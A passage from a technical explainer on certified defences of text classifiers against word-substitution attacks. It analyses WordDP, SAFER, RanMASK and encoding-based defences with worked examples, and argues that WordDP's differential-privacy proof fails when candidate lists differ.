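w(X′) = exp( ε · u(X′) / (2Δ) ),

and its probability is w(X′)/ρ, where ρ is the sum of the weights of all the candidates.

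The full algorithm, which Wang and colleagues call conceptual, works as follows:

1. Run the base classifier on every candidate and compute the weights.
2. Draw n candidates at random with the probabilities above.
3. Average the base classifier's scores over the draws, and return the label with the highest average.
4. Certify the prediction if the lower end of the leader's confidence interval is more than e^(2ε) times the upper end of every other label's interval.

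The last step uses PixelDP's certificate with δ = 0. The argument is that the random choice of sentence satisfies pure differential privacy, with any two reachable sentences as neighbours. Wang and colleagues call this property word differential privacy. Classifying the chosen sentence is post-processing, so the label scores keep the same ε, and the lemma on stable averages applies to them.

### Why nobody can run this version

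The first step runs the classifier on every candidate. For the review with 20 replaceable words, the 17 million candidates at L = 5 would take nearly five hours at a thousand classifications a second. Wang and colleagues' experiments went up to L = 40.

Ted describes a well-known shortcut for drawing from the exponential mechanism, which is to add Gumbel noise to each option's score and pick the option with the highest total. This avoids computing ρ, but it still requires a utility for every option, and in WordDP computing each utility means running the classifier once.

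A defender who had time for all those runs wouldn't need a smoothed classifier. The candidates are the reachable sentences, so classifying them all would show whether any of them changes the base classifier's label.

### The simulated version

In most applications of differential privacy, the chosen option is the thing that gets published, so its probability has to be exactly right. WordDP doesn't publish the sentences it draws. The certificate needs only their average score, and one can estimate an average under one set of probabilities by sampling with another set and reweighting the results. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Wang and colleagues use it in what they call the simulated exponential mechanism:

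1. Run the base classifier once on the original sentence X.
2. Draw n candidates, with every candidate equally likely.
3. Run the base classifier on each one, and compute its weight w from its scores and those of X.
4. Multiply each candidate's scores by its weight and add up the results for each label.

This takes n + 1 runs of the classifier however many candidates there are, so 1,000 samples need 1,001 runs. Drawing uniformly doesn't require a list of the candidates. If all the synonym sets are the same size, one can draw the number of words to change, with probability proportional to the number of candidates with that many changes, and then draw the positions and the replacements.

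To see why the reweighting works, let N be the number of candidates and g_c(X) the average score of label c under the exponential mechanism. Over many uniform draws, the average of w(X′) · f_c(X′) approaches

(1/N) · Σ w(X′) f_c(X′) = (ρ/N) · g_c(X).

The unknown factor ρ/N is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect which label has the highest average or whether that average is more than e^(2ε) times the second-highest.

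According to Wang and colleagues' main theorem, this version gives the same guarantee. If the lower bound on one label's reweighted score is more than e^(2ε) times the upper bound on every other label's, then with the chosen confidence no substitution of up to L words changes the prediction. Their formula adds up the weighted scores without normalizing them, but their confidence interval assumes scores between 0 and 1, so the example below divides by the sum of the weights to put the scores back on that scale.

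### A worked example

Suppose the review is "a clever and moving film", where "clever" and "smart" form one closed synonym class and "moving" and "touching" form another. With L = 2, there are four candidates. The table gives invented scores for the label "positive" and the resulting weights at ε = 1.

| Words used | Positive score | Distance from original | Utility | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
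| clever, moving (original) | 0.98 | 0 | 1.000 | 2.206 | 2.161 |
| smart, moving | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.980 | 2.171 | 2.106 |
| clever, touching | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.961 | 2.138 | 2.053 |
| smart, touching | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.375 | 1.346 | 0.659 |

In the last row, the positive score falls by 0.49 and the negative score rises by 0.49, so the distance is 0.98. The utility is e^(−0.98) ≈ 0.375, and the weight is exp(0.375/1.264), or about 1.35.

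Over many uniform draws the four candidates come up about equally often, so we can count each once. The weights add up to 7.86 and the last column to 6.98. The weighted average for "positive" is 6.98/7.86 = 0.888, which leaves 0.112 for "negative". To certify the prediction, the average for "positive" must exceed e² times the average for "negative". Since e² · 0.112 is about 0.83, the prediction is certified.

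If the attacker changes both words and submits "a smart and touching film", the base classifier misclassifies the review, giving it a positive score of only 0.49. The smoothed classifier still labels it positive. The four candidates are the same as before, but the defence now measures distances from the altered review's scores, and the altered review gets the largest weight. This lowers the positive average from 0.888 to 0.801, which is still well above one half.

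The example passes narrowly, since the top score must exceed 0.881. Confirming this at 99% confidence would require about 59,000 samples with Wang and colleagues' interval formula. The sharper condition for pure privacy, which they don't use, has a threshold of 0.816, and confirming it would take fewer than 600 samples.

### How far the weights depart from uniform

If all four candidates had equal weight, the positive average would be 0.85 and the certificate would fail, because e² · 0.15 is about 1.11, which exceeds 0.85. The weighting therefore matters in this case, although it changes the average by less than 0.04. The original sentence has a 28% chance of being sampled, compared with 25% under uniform sampling, and the sentence that fools the classifier still has a 17% chance.

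The weights can't differ much more than this. The highest possible utility is 1 and the lowest, on Wang and colleagues' assumption, is 1/e. The ratio between the largest and smallest weights is therefore at most

exp( ε · (1 − 1/e) / (2Δ) ) = e^(ε/2),

because Δ is also 1 − 1/e and the two cancel. At ε = 1, the most favoured candidate gets at most 1.65 times the weight of the least favoured.

A different utility function whose sensitivity equals its whole range wouldn't help, because the two would still cancel. The restaurant poll can favour one option more strongly because one voter can move a count by only 1, while the counts can range from 0 to 11. At ε = 1, a unanimous favourite would have e^5.5 ≈ 245 times the weight of a restaurant with no votes.

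When there are many candidates, WordDP almost never samples the original sentence. With 17 million candidates and ε = 1, the probability of sampling it is at most about one in ten million. WordDP averages mostly over sentences with nearly the maximum number of changed words, whereas image noise like PixelDP's usually produces pictures close to the original.

### What a larger ε gains and costs

A larger ε lets the weights differ more, so the average moves towards the classifier's score for the original sentence. It also weakens the privacy guarantee, and the certificate makes up for this by demanding a larger lead. The four-candidate example shows both effects:

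| ε | Largest possible ratio of weights | Positive average in the example | Average needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 0.870 | 0.731 |
| 1.0 | 1.65 | 0.888 | 0.881 |
| 1.5 | 2.12 | 0.903 | 0.953 |

The average rises by only 0.03 between ε = 0.5 and ε = 1.5, while the threshold rises by 0.22, so the prediction is no longer certified. On IMDB, Wang and colleagues found that the share of certified reviews approached zero when ε was around 1.5.

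They also warn that a very small ε hurts accuracy, because the mechanism stops favouring sentences whose scores resemble the original's. In the example, this loss is small. As ε approaches 0, the average falls only to 0.85, the value for uniform sampling, while the threshold falls to one half. The stated condition then requires only that one label have the highest unweighted average over the candidates.

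A defender who doesn't need a certificate can make ε much larger. *Towards the Robustness of Deep Learning Systems Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, 2022), by WordDP's first author, describes an uncertified version with ε = 10, which allows one candidate to have e^5, or about 148, times the weight of another. This version also removes the minus sign from the exponent, which reverses the utility function and gives the most weight to the sentences whose scores differ most from the input's. Wang assumes that most of the sentences around an adversarial example are harmless, so if the input is an attack, the candidates whose scores differ from the input's are likely to be classified correctly.

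With the invented scores above, the reversed utility raises the altered review's positive average from 0.801 to 0.970. But when the input is the original review, it gives nearly all the weight to the misleading sentence, and the average falls from 0.888 to 0.502. The defence can't detect whether a review has been altered, so improving results on attacked texts can worsen them on ordinary ones.

### Training on altered sentences

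As with PixelDP, the certificate holds however the base classifier was trained, but training without the randomness makes certificates harder to earn.

Wang and colleagues therefore trained their classifier, a small LSTM (a neural network that reads a text one word at a time), in two stages. They first trained it on ordinary texts for several passes through the data, until it performed reasonably well. They then continued with altered texts, drawing one random sentence other than the original from each training text's candidate set. Training needed only one draw per text, while a certificate needs many.

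In the worked example, such training would aim to raise the 0.49 score for "smart, touching". If that score rose to 0.90 and the others stayed the same, the weighted average at ε = 1 would be 0.954, and 1,000 samples would be enough for a certificate.

Wang later applied WordDP to BERT without this second stage, arguing that it is unrealistic to add a noise layer to a pretrained model and keep it there throughout training. This objection is weaker for WordDP than for PixelDP because WordDP changes only the input words. One could fine-tune BERT on randomly altered texts without adding a layer or repeating the pretraining.

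## Does WordDP's proof hold?

WordDP's proof fails whenever L is smaller than the number of words in the input that have synonyms. The defence then chooses from different lists of sentences for the original input and an altered version, so the choice isn't differentially private. The proof works, after small repairs, when every version of a sentence has the same list. But then a plain average gives the same protection without differential privacy, and so does replacing each word with a fixed synonym.

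No published correction or critique seems to point this out. The ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, lists no erratum for Wang and colleagues' paper. Wang's dissertation repeats the proof, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes the guarantee without examining the proof.

### Where the argument breaks

Wang and colleagues take the lemma on stable averages and the certificate from Lecuyer and colleagues. The lemma and certificate are both sound for text, but they assume a differentially private procedure, and WordDP's random choice of a sentence usually isn't differentially private.

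To see why, write w_X(z) for the weight of candidate z when the input is X, and ρ(X) for the total weight of all the candidates. If the input changes from X to X′, the probability of choosing z changes by the factor

P_X(z) / P_X′(z) = ( w_X(z) / w_X′(z) ) · ( ρ(X′) / ρ(X) ).

The exponential mechanism is private because each of the two fractions on the right is at most e^(ε/2). These bounds require z to be on both lists and both totals to cover the same candidates. The restaurant poll meets these requirements because the options are A, B and C however people vote. In WordDP, the options are the sentences within L substitutions of the input, so changing the input changes the options. This is easy to miss because the paper usually writes the candidate set as S(L), which omits the input, although the formula for ρ has S(X, L).

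With L = 1, the candidates for the earlier review "a clever and moving film" are the review itself, "a smart and moving film" and "a clever and touching film". If the attacker submits "a smart and moving film", the candidates are that sentence, the original and "a smart and touching film". The defence can therefore select "a clever and touching film" for the original review but never for the altered one. Pure differential privacy would require that sentence's probability under the original to be at most e^ε times zero, which is zero.

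The same thing happens for every L below the number of replaceable words. Suppose the attacker swaps one word. A sentence that keeps the original word and changes L others is L substitutions from the original input and L + 1 from the altered one, so it appears only on the original input's list.

The defender can't solve this by always using the original's list, because they see only the submitted text and don't know whether it is the original.

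The mismatch is also large. For the review with 20 replaceable words, four alternatives for each and L = 3, the list has 76,081 sentences. After one substitution, the old and new lists share 14,065 sentences, or 18%. After three, they share 1,757, or 2.3%. Allowing a positive δ wouldn't help much. If every candidate were equally likely, δ would have to be at least 0.82 to cover one substitution and 0.98 to cover three. A smoothed score could then fall from 1 to almost 0.

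### A certificate that fails

WordDP's proof fails, and its conclusion is also false. Suppose a sentence X has ten words, each with one synonym, and L = 1. The candidates for X are X itself and the ten sentences with one word swapped. Suppose also that the base classifier gives label A a score of 1 on these 11 sentences and label B a score of 1 on every other sentence.

All the candidates for X have label A, so A's smoothed score is 1 and B's is 0. These scores pass WordDP's test for any ε, given enough samples. At ε = 1 and 99% confidence, a little over 200 samples are enough.

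The attacker swaps one word to make X′. Of the 11 sentences within one swap of X′, only X and X′ are also within one swap of X. The other nine are two swaps from X, so the base classifier labels them B.

| Input | Candidates labelled A | A's score with equal weights | A's score with WordDP's weights, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 11 of 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X′ | 2 of 11 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

WordDP gives the two A sentences more weight because the base classifier labels X′ itself as A. Each has a weight of 2.21, compared with 1.11 for each B sentence, so A's share is 4.41/14.43, or about 0.31. The share is 0.27 if we treat the largest distance between two lists of scores as 1, as Wang and colleagues do. Either way, the smoothed classifier labels X′ as B, even though WordDP has certified that no single substitution can change the label from A.

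A larger ε would favour the A sentences more strongly, and in this example A keeps its lead on X′ if ε is above about 2.2. But the same construction with 100 words leaves A with two of 101 candidates, so ε would have to exceed 5.7. A long enough sentence can break the guarantee for any ε the defender chooses.

This base classifier is artificial. A real network, especially one trained on randomly altered texts, is unlikely to change its answer exactly at the edge of one input's candidate list, so many predictions that pass WordDP's test may be safe in practice. But the theorem is supposed to hold for any base classifier, and a defender who could assume the network was well behaved wouldn't need a certificate. Wang and colleagues did find errors on altered versions of certified inputs, although the classifier may have already misclassified some of the original inputs.

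### When the proof works

The first step of the proof is valid if the original and all its altered versions have the same candidates. With WordDP's own candidate lists, this requires every synonym set to be a closed class, which Wang and colleagues already assume, and L to be at least the number of replaceable words. The list then contains every combination of synonyms, whichever combination someone submits. The worked example in which "clever" and "moving" could both change meets these conditions. Wang and colleagues' largest setting, L = 40, would be enough for a short news item but not for many film reviews.

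For longer texts, the defender could ignore L when building the list and include every combination of synonyms. The certificate would then cover an attack of any size, but the random sentences would be further from the input. In the review with 20 replaceable words, a random combination changes 16 of them on average, whereas a sentence from the original list for L = 3 changes at most three.

With a shared list, the published proof still contains several smaller mistakes, all of which we can fix.

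One problem with WordDP's proof is that its sensitivity is too small. The distance between two lists of scores can reach 2, not 1, so the lowest possible utility is e^(−2), not e^(−1), and the sensitivity Δ should be 1 − e^(−2), about 0.865, instead of 0.632. With the published value, the argument proves privacy only at 1.37ε. A defender can fix this by either using the larger Δ or halving the distance.

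The lemma for the simulated version, which draws candidates uniformly and reweights their scores, also contains a mistake. It converts between ordinary and reweighted averages by multiplying by ρ/N, where N is the number of candidates and ρ is the total of their weights. The lemma uses the same ρ for both inputs, but ρ depends on the input because the weights do. In the worked example, with the published Δ, ρ is 7.86 for the original review and 6.27 for "a smart and touching film".

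We can avoid ρ altogether by working directly with the reweighted averages. For label c, let

G_c(X) = (1/N) · Σ w_X(z) f_c(z),

where the sum covers the shared list. With the corrected Δ, changing the input changes each weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The classifier's scores f_c(z) don't depend on which version someone submitted. So if k is the leading label and i is any other,

G_k(X′) ≥ e^(−ε/2) · G_k(X)

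G_i(X′) ≤ e^(ε/2) · G_i(X).

Label k therefore still wins on X′ if

G_k(X) > e^ε · G_i(X).

This condition is weaker than WordDP's, which requires the top label's score to be more than e^(2ε) times any other label's. Half of the privacy budget in the exponential mechanism allows for changes in the total weight. Those changes multiply every label's score by the same amount, so they can't affect which label scores highest. PixelDP's general certificate still has to allow for them because it relies only on the procedure being private, not on how the procedure works.

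For two classes at ε = 1, the repaired condition requires a top score above 0.731, compared with 0.881 for WordDP's condition and 0.816 for the sharper condition for pure differential privacy. Even with WordDP's incorrect sensitivity Δ, the top score needs to be only e^(1.37ε) times the runner-up's. WordDP's published threshold of e^(2ε) is therefore safe, apart from sampling error, when the candidates are shared.

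The published confidence interval also needs fixing. It assumes scores between 0 and 1, but a weighted score can be as high as e^(ε/(2Δ)), which at ε = 1 is 2.21 with the published Δ and 1.78 with the corrected one. The published formula also uses a sum instead of a mean, so the total grows with n while the interval shrinks. Taking a mean and dividing every weight by the largest possible weight fixes both problems. The weighted scores then lie between 0 and 1, and dividing them all by the same number doesn't affect the comparison between labels.

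The last line of the proof is too strong, but the error doesn't affect the certificate. According to that line, the leader's score on the altered input is still more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's. In the worked example, the altered review has scores of 0.801 and 0.199, a ratio of about four, whereas e^(2ε) is e², or 7.39. The earlier steps prove only that the leader stays ahead, which is all a certificate needs.

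Applying the repairs to that example lowers the positive score of "a clever and moving film" from 0.888 to 0.879, because the larger Δ makes the weights more equal. The new score would fall just below WordDP's threshold of 0.881, but it is well above the repaired threshold of 0.731. About 160 samples would be enough to confirm at 99% confidence that the score exceeds the repaired threshold, compared with 59,000 under the original condition.

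### Why the repaired version doesn't need ε

If all versions of a sentence have the same candidates, they also have the same plain average over those candidates, so any lead is enough for a certificate. In the worked example, no substitution can move the plain average from 0.85, even though that score fails WordDP's condition at ε = 1.

With a shared list, the smoothed scores differ between versions only because of WordDP's weights, so the privacy parameter limits a difference that the defence itself introduced. In return, the weights pull the average slightly towards the classifier's score for the submitted text, which can hurt when that text is an attack.

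Ye and colleagues' defence, SAFER, already uses equal weights, and some words share a list of replacements. If a chain of synonyms connects fewer than 100 words, each word can be randomly replaced by any word in the group, so swapping words within the group doesn't change the smoothed scores.

The defender still has to estimate a plain average by sampling. If two labels are nearly tied, separate samples for the original and the altered text could give different answers. To prevent this, the defender can choose the random sentences once for each combination of classes and reuse them for every version of the text. All versions then get the same prediction without needing a confidence interval, even if the defender uses only one sentence. Using one fixed sentence amounts to replacing each word with a representative of its synonym class.

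### Replacing words instead of averaging

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) develops this kind of defence against typing errors. An encoder groups similar words into clusters and replaces every word with the most frequent member of its cluster. The classifier can be any model, and it takes only encoded text as input, both in training and at prediction time. If all the altered versions of an input have the same encoding, the classifier gives them all the same label.

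The difficulty is deciding which words to cluster together. Jones and colleagues tried two methods. The first puts any two words in the same cluster if an attacker could turn them into the same misspelling. This can merge words that aren't directly confusable. For instance, "at" and "about" share no misspelling, but each shares one with "abet", so all three end up together.

The second method can leave some confusable words in separate clusters. It starts with every word in its own cluster and merges clusters as long as this improves a score. The score is higher when each word's misspellings have few different encodings, and lower when several frequent words share a cluster. An altered input may then have more than one possible encoding, but usually few enough to classify them all. Most inputs in two of the test collections had fewer than nine.

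Their attacker could make one edit inside every word, such as inserting a letter or swapping two neighbouring ones, but could not change the first or last letter. Under these rules, "the movie was miserable" has over 431 million possible versions. The table gives averages over six language tasks.

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% (search attack) |
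| BERT with fully joined clusters | 72.7% | 70.0% (all versions) |
| BERT with partly joined clusters | 76.1% | 71.3% (all versions) |

The last two figures for accuracy under attack cover every version the attacker could make, with no sampling. For the 0.009% of test inputs that had more than 10,000 possible encodings, Jones and colleagues counted the attack as successful. Wang and colleagues wrongly list Robust Encodings among defences that offer no theoretical guarantee. Its guarantee is stronger than the one WordDP aims for, because it has no chance of a sampling error.

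Jones and colleagues say their framework extends easily to synonyms, but they tested it only on typing errors. Fully joined clusters would have the problem Jia and colleagues found when chaining synonyms together put "good" with "bad". Partly joined clusters could avoid this, but the number of possible encodings multiplies with each word whose synonyms lie in different clusters. With two possible encodings for each such word, 13 words give 8,192 encodings and 20 give over a million. Checking every encoding may therefore be practical for single sentences but not for long reviews.

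Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, built an encoder for synonyms. Their Synonym Encoding Method goes through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the least. A word without a code takes the code of its closest synonym that has one, or becomes its own code if none of its synonyms has one. The method then gives the word's code to any of its synonyms that still lack one.

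When the synonym sets are closed classes, this gives every class a single code, so no substitution can change the encoded text. If the sets overlap, some substitutions can still change it. Suppose "good" is a synonym of "decent", "decent" of "passable", and "passable" of "mediocre", with no other links between them, and "good" and "mediocre" are the most frequent of the four. Then "good" and "decent" share one code, "passable" and "mediocre" share another, and replacing "decent" with "passable" changes the classifier's input.

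Wang, Jin and colleagues tested their method with three attack programs but didn't offer a certificate. A defender could add one as Jones and colleagues did, by listing the codes the attacker can reach and classifying every resulting text.

An encoder discards information, so a classifier that receives "funny" and "laughable" as the same word can't use the difference between them. A defence that withstands every swap within closed classes on a given input must give all versions of that input the same label, so its answer there can't depend on the difference either. The encoder can still lose accuracy on other inputs, where a less restricted classifier would label the original text correctly but change its answer after a swap.

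## How do random substitution and masking give a guarantee?

WordDP's proof fails because the original text and an altered version have different lists of random sentences. The lists also differ in SAFER, the defence of Ye and colleagues, but SAFER measures the difference and certifies a prediction only if its lead is too large for that difference to overturn. RanMASK does the same using copies of the text with most words hidden. Neither method uses the exponential mechanism, and a short counting argument proves both methods' bounds.

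### Random substitution

Besides the synonym set available to the attacker, SAFER gives each word a perturbation set of words the defence may use. Ye and colleagues build this set from all the words that chains of synonyms link to the original word. If this group has at most 100 words, each member's perturbation set is the whole group. If it is larger, each member gets the 100 words in the group that are closest to it in the vector space. A limit of 100 gave the highest certified accuracy on IMDB among the five they tried, which ranged from 20 to 1,000.

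To classify a text, the defence makes many random copies of it. In each copy, it replaces every word with a member of that word's perturbation set, which includes the original word. Each member is equally likely, and each word's replacement is chosen independently. The base classifier labels every copy, and the defence returns the most common label. A word with 100 members in its set stays the same only 1% of the time, so the copies can differ greatly from the original. Ye and colleagues therefore train the base classifier on sentences randomised in the same way. For BERT, they adjust only the top layer.

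### How far a score can move

Suppose "good" and its synonym "decent" each have a perturbation set of 100 words, and the two sets have 90 words in common. Their overlap is then 0.9. The attacker can choose any synonym, so what matters is the lowest overlap between a word x and any member of its synonym set S_x. Writing P_x for the perturbation set of x and |P_x| for its size, Ye and colleagues define

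q_x = min |P_x ∩ P_x′| / |P_x|, over all x′ in S_x.

Now let the attacker turn the text X into X′. The defence can produce a particular random sentence from both texts only if each of its words is in the perturbation sets for both. Unaltered words always meet this requirement. For an altered word, a share of at least q_x of the choices does. The choices are independent, so we multiply these shares to find how many of the random sentences the two texts have in common. The worst case is that the attacker changes the L words with the lowest overlaps, q₁ to q_L. The share of sentences that only one of the texts can produce is therefore at most

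D = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_L.

A word and its synonym belong to the same connected group, so their perturbation sets are the same size, and each shared sentence is equally likely to come from either text. The shared sentences therefore contribute the same number of votes to each label before and after the attack. Only the others can make a difference, so for every label c

|g_c(X′) − g_c(X)| ≤ D.

Ye and colleagues reach the same bound by a longer route, searching over all possible base classifiers for the one whose score moves most.

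At worst, the leading label k loses D and another label i gains D. The prediction is safe if

g_k(X) − g_i(X) > 2D.

For example, suppose three words in a text have an overlap of 0.9 and the rest have an overlap of 1. Then D = 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, and the gap between the top two scores must exceed 0.542. With two labels, the top label needs more than 77.1% of the votes. The guarantee then holds even if an attacker changes every word in the text, because words with an overlap of 1 don't change the product.

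The defender must also allow for sampling error. Ye and colleagues draw 5,000 random sentences and use Hoeffding's inequality at 99% confidence. With two labels, this adds about 0.046 to the required gap, so the estimated gap in the example would have to exceed 0.588.

### Words that cost nothing

An overlap of 1 is common because it applies to every word whose whole connected group fits in the perturbation set. All members of such a group have the same perturbation set, so swapping one for another doesn't affect the votes, as with a closed synonym class. If every word in a text is like this, D is zero and any lead is enough.

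Words in larger groups reduce the guarantee because each has its own set of 100 nearest words, and replacing a word with a synonym adds some words to this set and drops others. Raising the limit above 100 would increase the overlap between sets, but it would also bring in more distant words. In a group that connects "good" to "terrible", a large enough perturbation set would contain both.

The gap cannot exceed 1, so a certificate is possible only if D is below 0.5. Six words, each with an overlap of 0.9, give D = 0.469, so the vote must be nearly unanimous for the prediction to be certified. A seventh such word raises D to 0.522, and no prediction can be certified.

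### Why the bound is tight

A better proof couldn't reduce the required gap if the defender knows only the scores of the top two labels. Ye and colleagues show this by constructing a base classifier for which the leader loses the full D and the runner-up gains the full D when the attacker switches texts. The classifier returns the leader on every sentence that only the original text can produce, and the runner-up on every sentence that only the altered text can produce. On sentences that both texts can produce, it divides its outputs so that the two labels have the scores the defender observed.

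In the example with three words, suppose the scores are 0.75 and 0.25. The gap of 0.5 is just short of the required 0.542. With the constructed classifier, the attack lowers the leading score to 0.479 and raises the other score to 0.521, which changes the label. The largest drop and the largest rise can occur together here, so the condition cannot be sharpened as it can for pure privacy.

The bound is tight only in this sense. A trained network is unlikely to vote so differently on two similar sets of sentences, so many predictions that fail the test may be safe.

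### Differential privacy with ε = 0

We can also read SAFER as a differentially private defence. Ye and colleagues don't present it this way, so the interpretation offered here isn't theirs. It starts from total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For the random sentences that SAFER draws from X and X′, this distance is at most D. If ε = 0, the factor e^ε is 1 and the definition of differential privacy becomes

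P(A(X) ∈ S) ≤ P(A(X′) ∈ S) + δ,

which limits the total variation distance to δ. Ghazi and Issa (2023), in *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy*, note this equivalence. SAFER's random choice of sentence therefore satisfies (0, D)-differential privacy, with any two texts that differ by an allowed attack as neighbours.

PixelDP's certificate requires g_k(X) > e^(2ε) · g_i(X) + (1 + e^ε)δ. Setting ε = 0 and δ = D gives

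g_k(X) > g_i(X) + 2D,

which is SAFER's condition. Lecuyer and colleagues define differential privacy only for ε above zero, but their proof also works at zero.

A larger ε wouldn't allow a smaller δ. Sentences that both texts can produce have the same probability under each, so the factor e^ε isn't needed for them. A sentence that only one text can produce has zero probability under the other, and multiplying zero by e^ε still gives zero. δ therefore has to account for the entire difference between the two texts' probabilities, but WordDP's proof sets it to zero.

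The product in D also has a counterpart in privacy theory. Ghazi and Issa show that if one random output has a total variation distance of at most η, then k such outputs together have a distance of at most 1 − (1 − η)^k. In SAFER, each altered word yields one such output. With η = 0.1 and three words, the bound is again 0.271. The general rule for group privacy, with ε = 0, would add the three values of δ and give 0.3.

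A δ of 0.271 would be useless for protecting personal data, because a procedure that published the whole database 27.1% of the time, and nothing otherwise, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) therefore warns that a small total variation distance doesn't by itself prove differential privacy in the usual sense. A large δ does less harm in a certificate, because the defender can check whether the lead is big enough for the guarantee to hold despite it.

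### Random masking

SAFER requires the defender to know which synonyms the attacker will use. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, remove this requirement by hiding words instead of replacing them with synonyms. Their defence, RanMASK, puts a mask symbol at a fixed share of the positions in a text, chosen at random and often as many as 90%. The base classifier labels many such copies, and the prediction is decided by a vote over those labels. BERT and similar models suit this task because their pretraining was largely predicting masked words, but Zeng and colleagues still train the classifier on masked texts. *RobustMask* (2025) extends the method to models that rank texts.

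The bound comes from Levine and Feizi (2019), who removed random pixels from images in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. Suppose a text has m words, the defence keeps s of them visible, and the attacker changes L. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(m, s) equally likely choices of visible positions, and C(m − L, s) of them avoid every altered word. In those cases the original text and the altered one give exactly the same masked copy, so the votes are the same. No label's score can therefore change by more than

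D = 1 − C(m − L, s) / C(m, s).

If a text has 50 words, five of them are left visible at random, and an attacker alters two, the chance that no altered word is visible is C(48, 5)/C(50, 5) = (45 · 44)/(50 · 49), or about 0.808. D is therefore 0.192, and the gap between the top two labels' scores must exceed 2D, or 0.384. With only two labels, the top score must be above 0.692.

Keeping a tenth of the words has almost the same effect as an overlap of 0.9 for every altered word in SAFER:

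| Words altered | D for SAFER, overlap 0.9 each | D for masking, 5 of 50 words visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.192 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.276 |
| 6 | 0.469 | 0.487 |
| 7 | 0.522 | 0.546 |

Masking also satisfies (0, D)-differential privacy, for the same reason. Levine and Feizi come close to this interpretation when they call their condition on the gap analogous to the certificate of Lecuyer and colleagues. Their other condition, g_k(X) − D > 0.5, uses only the leader's score. It is harder to satisfy when there are more than two labels, but it requires a confidence interval for only one score.

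PixelDP's certificate covers masking when ε = 0, so it can be extended to attacks that change a limited number of words. Zeng and colleagues say it can't, because PixelDP measures attacks by norms such as the 1-norm and 2-norm, but that limit applies only to its Laplace and Gaussian noise.

The proof counts a copy as lost if even one altered word is visible. In the example, at least one of the two altered words is visible in 19.2% of the copies, but both are visible in only 0.8%. Zeng and colleagues argue that an attack usually needs most of its altered words to succeed. If so, RanMASK should withstand many attacks that its certificate doesn't cover.

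The formula for D also requires every set of positions to be equally likely to be masked. In some of their attack tests, Zeng and colleagues use a language model to find suspicious-looking words and mask those more often. The formula doesn't cover this version, because an altered word can change which positions the defence masks.

### What the refined certificate adds

Levine and Feizi's bound assumes that the leader could lose every copy in which an altered word is visible. But some of those copies may not have voted for the leader in the first place. Zeng and colleagues therefore define β as the share of these copies, for the original text, that do vote for the leader. The leader can lose at most β · D, so the prediction is safe if

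g_k(X) − β · D > 0.5.

This theorem is correct, and its condition is easier to meet whenever β is below 1. But β depends on which words the attacker changes, which the defender doesn't know. Zeng and colleagues replace β with the leading class's overall score, g_k(X). In the example with 50 words, this lowers the required top score from 0.692 to 0.619. They found the two quantities almost identical on two datasets, but they chose the altered positions at random. A real attacker looks for the most influential words, as TextFooler does.

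Using the positive score in place of β can lead to a false certificate. Suppose a 50-word review has two decisive words, and the defence keeps five words visible in each copy. At least one decisive word is visible in 19.2% of the copies. The base classifier labels all of these "positive", so β is 1 for the two words, and it labels enough of the other copies "positive" to bring the total to 65%. The test uses 0.65 for β and gives 0.65 − 0.65 · 0.192 = 0.525, so the prediction passes. If an attacker then replaces both decisive words, and the classifier labels every copy that shows a replacement "negative", the positive score falls to 0.65 − 0.192 = 0.458 and the label changes.

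A defender can avoid this by setting β to 1, which gives Levine and Feizi's certificate. The defender can also estimate β for every set of words the attacker might change and use the largest value, allowing for sampling error in all the estimates. The number of sets grows quickly with their size, from 1,225 pairs of positions in a 50-word text to over two million sets of five. *MaskPure* (2024), a later defence that also masks words, still uses the leader's score in place of β.

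In *CluCERT*, Wang and colleagues argue that masking disrupts meaning and grammar, so they fill the masked positions with related words. If the fill-in step uses only the masked text, it is post-processing and the bound still holds. But if it looks up synonyms for the hidden word, an attacker who changes that word can affect the copy even when its position is masked, and D no longer limits the change in the votes. *CluCERT* also multiplies D by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which represents how stable the filled-in text is. As with β, a value below 1 is safe only if it holds for the worst attack.

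### What each method assumes about the attacker

SAFER's guarantee covers only substitutions from the synonym sets, but it can hold even if the attacker changes every word. RanMASK's guarantee covers any replacement, including misspellings and words that another language model suggests, but only for a limited number of positions. When five of 50 words are left visible, it covers at most six positions, however confident the classifier is.

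Zeng and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. Some of TextFooler's candidates, for instance, may not be on the defender's list. Without this assumption, RanMASK has to treat every word as equally open to attack, even one with no synonyms, and its certificate also covers replacing "good" with "terrible". Such a replacement may change the correct label, so a certificate can require the prediction to stay the same when it should change.

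Neither certificate, as stated, covers inserted or deleted words. Zeng and colleagues suggest handling insertions by adding a blank symbol to the original text wherever the attacker has added a word. The resulting guarantee applies to the padded text, but the classifier's original prediction was made on the text without padding. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that inserting a single word voids a certificate that covers only substitutions.

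### The effect of length

For SAFER, text length matters mainly when L is unlimited, as in Ye and colleagues' experiments. Every word with an overlap below 1 then adds a factor to the product, and longer texts usually have more such words. Twenty words with an overlap of 0.99 give D = 0.182, but 20 words with an overlap of 0.9 give D = 0.878, which rules out a certificate. If L is fixed, only the L lowest overlaps count, although a longer text is more likely to contain a few very low ones.

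Very short texts are the hardest to certify with RanMASK. In a two-word text with one word visible and one altered, D is 0.5 and no score is high enough to certify the prediction. In a three-word text, again with one word visible and one altered, D is 1/3 and the top score must exceed 0.833. In longer texts, D for a given L barely changes with length if the defence keeps the same share of words visible. With two altered words, D is 0.192 for a text of 50 words with five visible, and 0.190 for one of 200 words with 20 visible.

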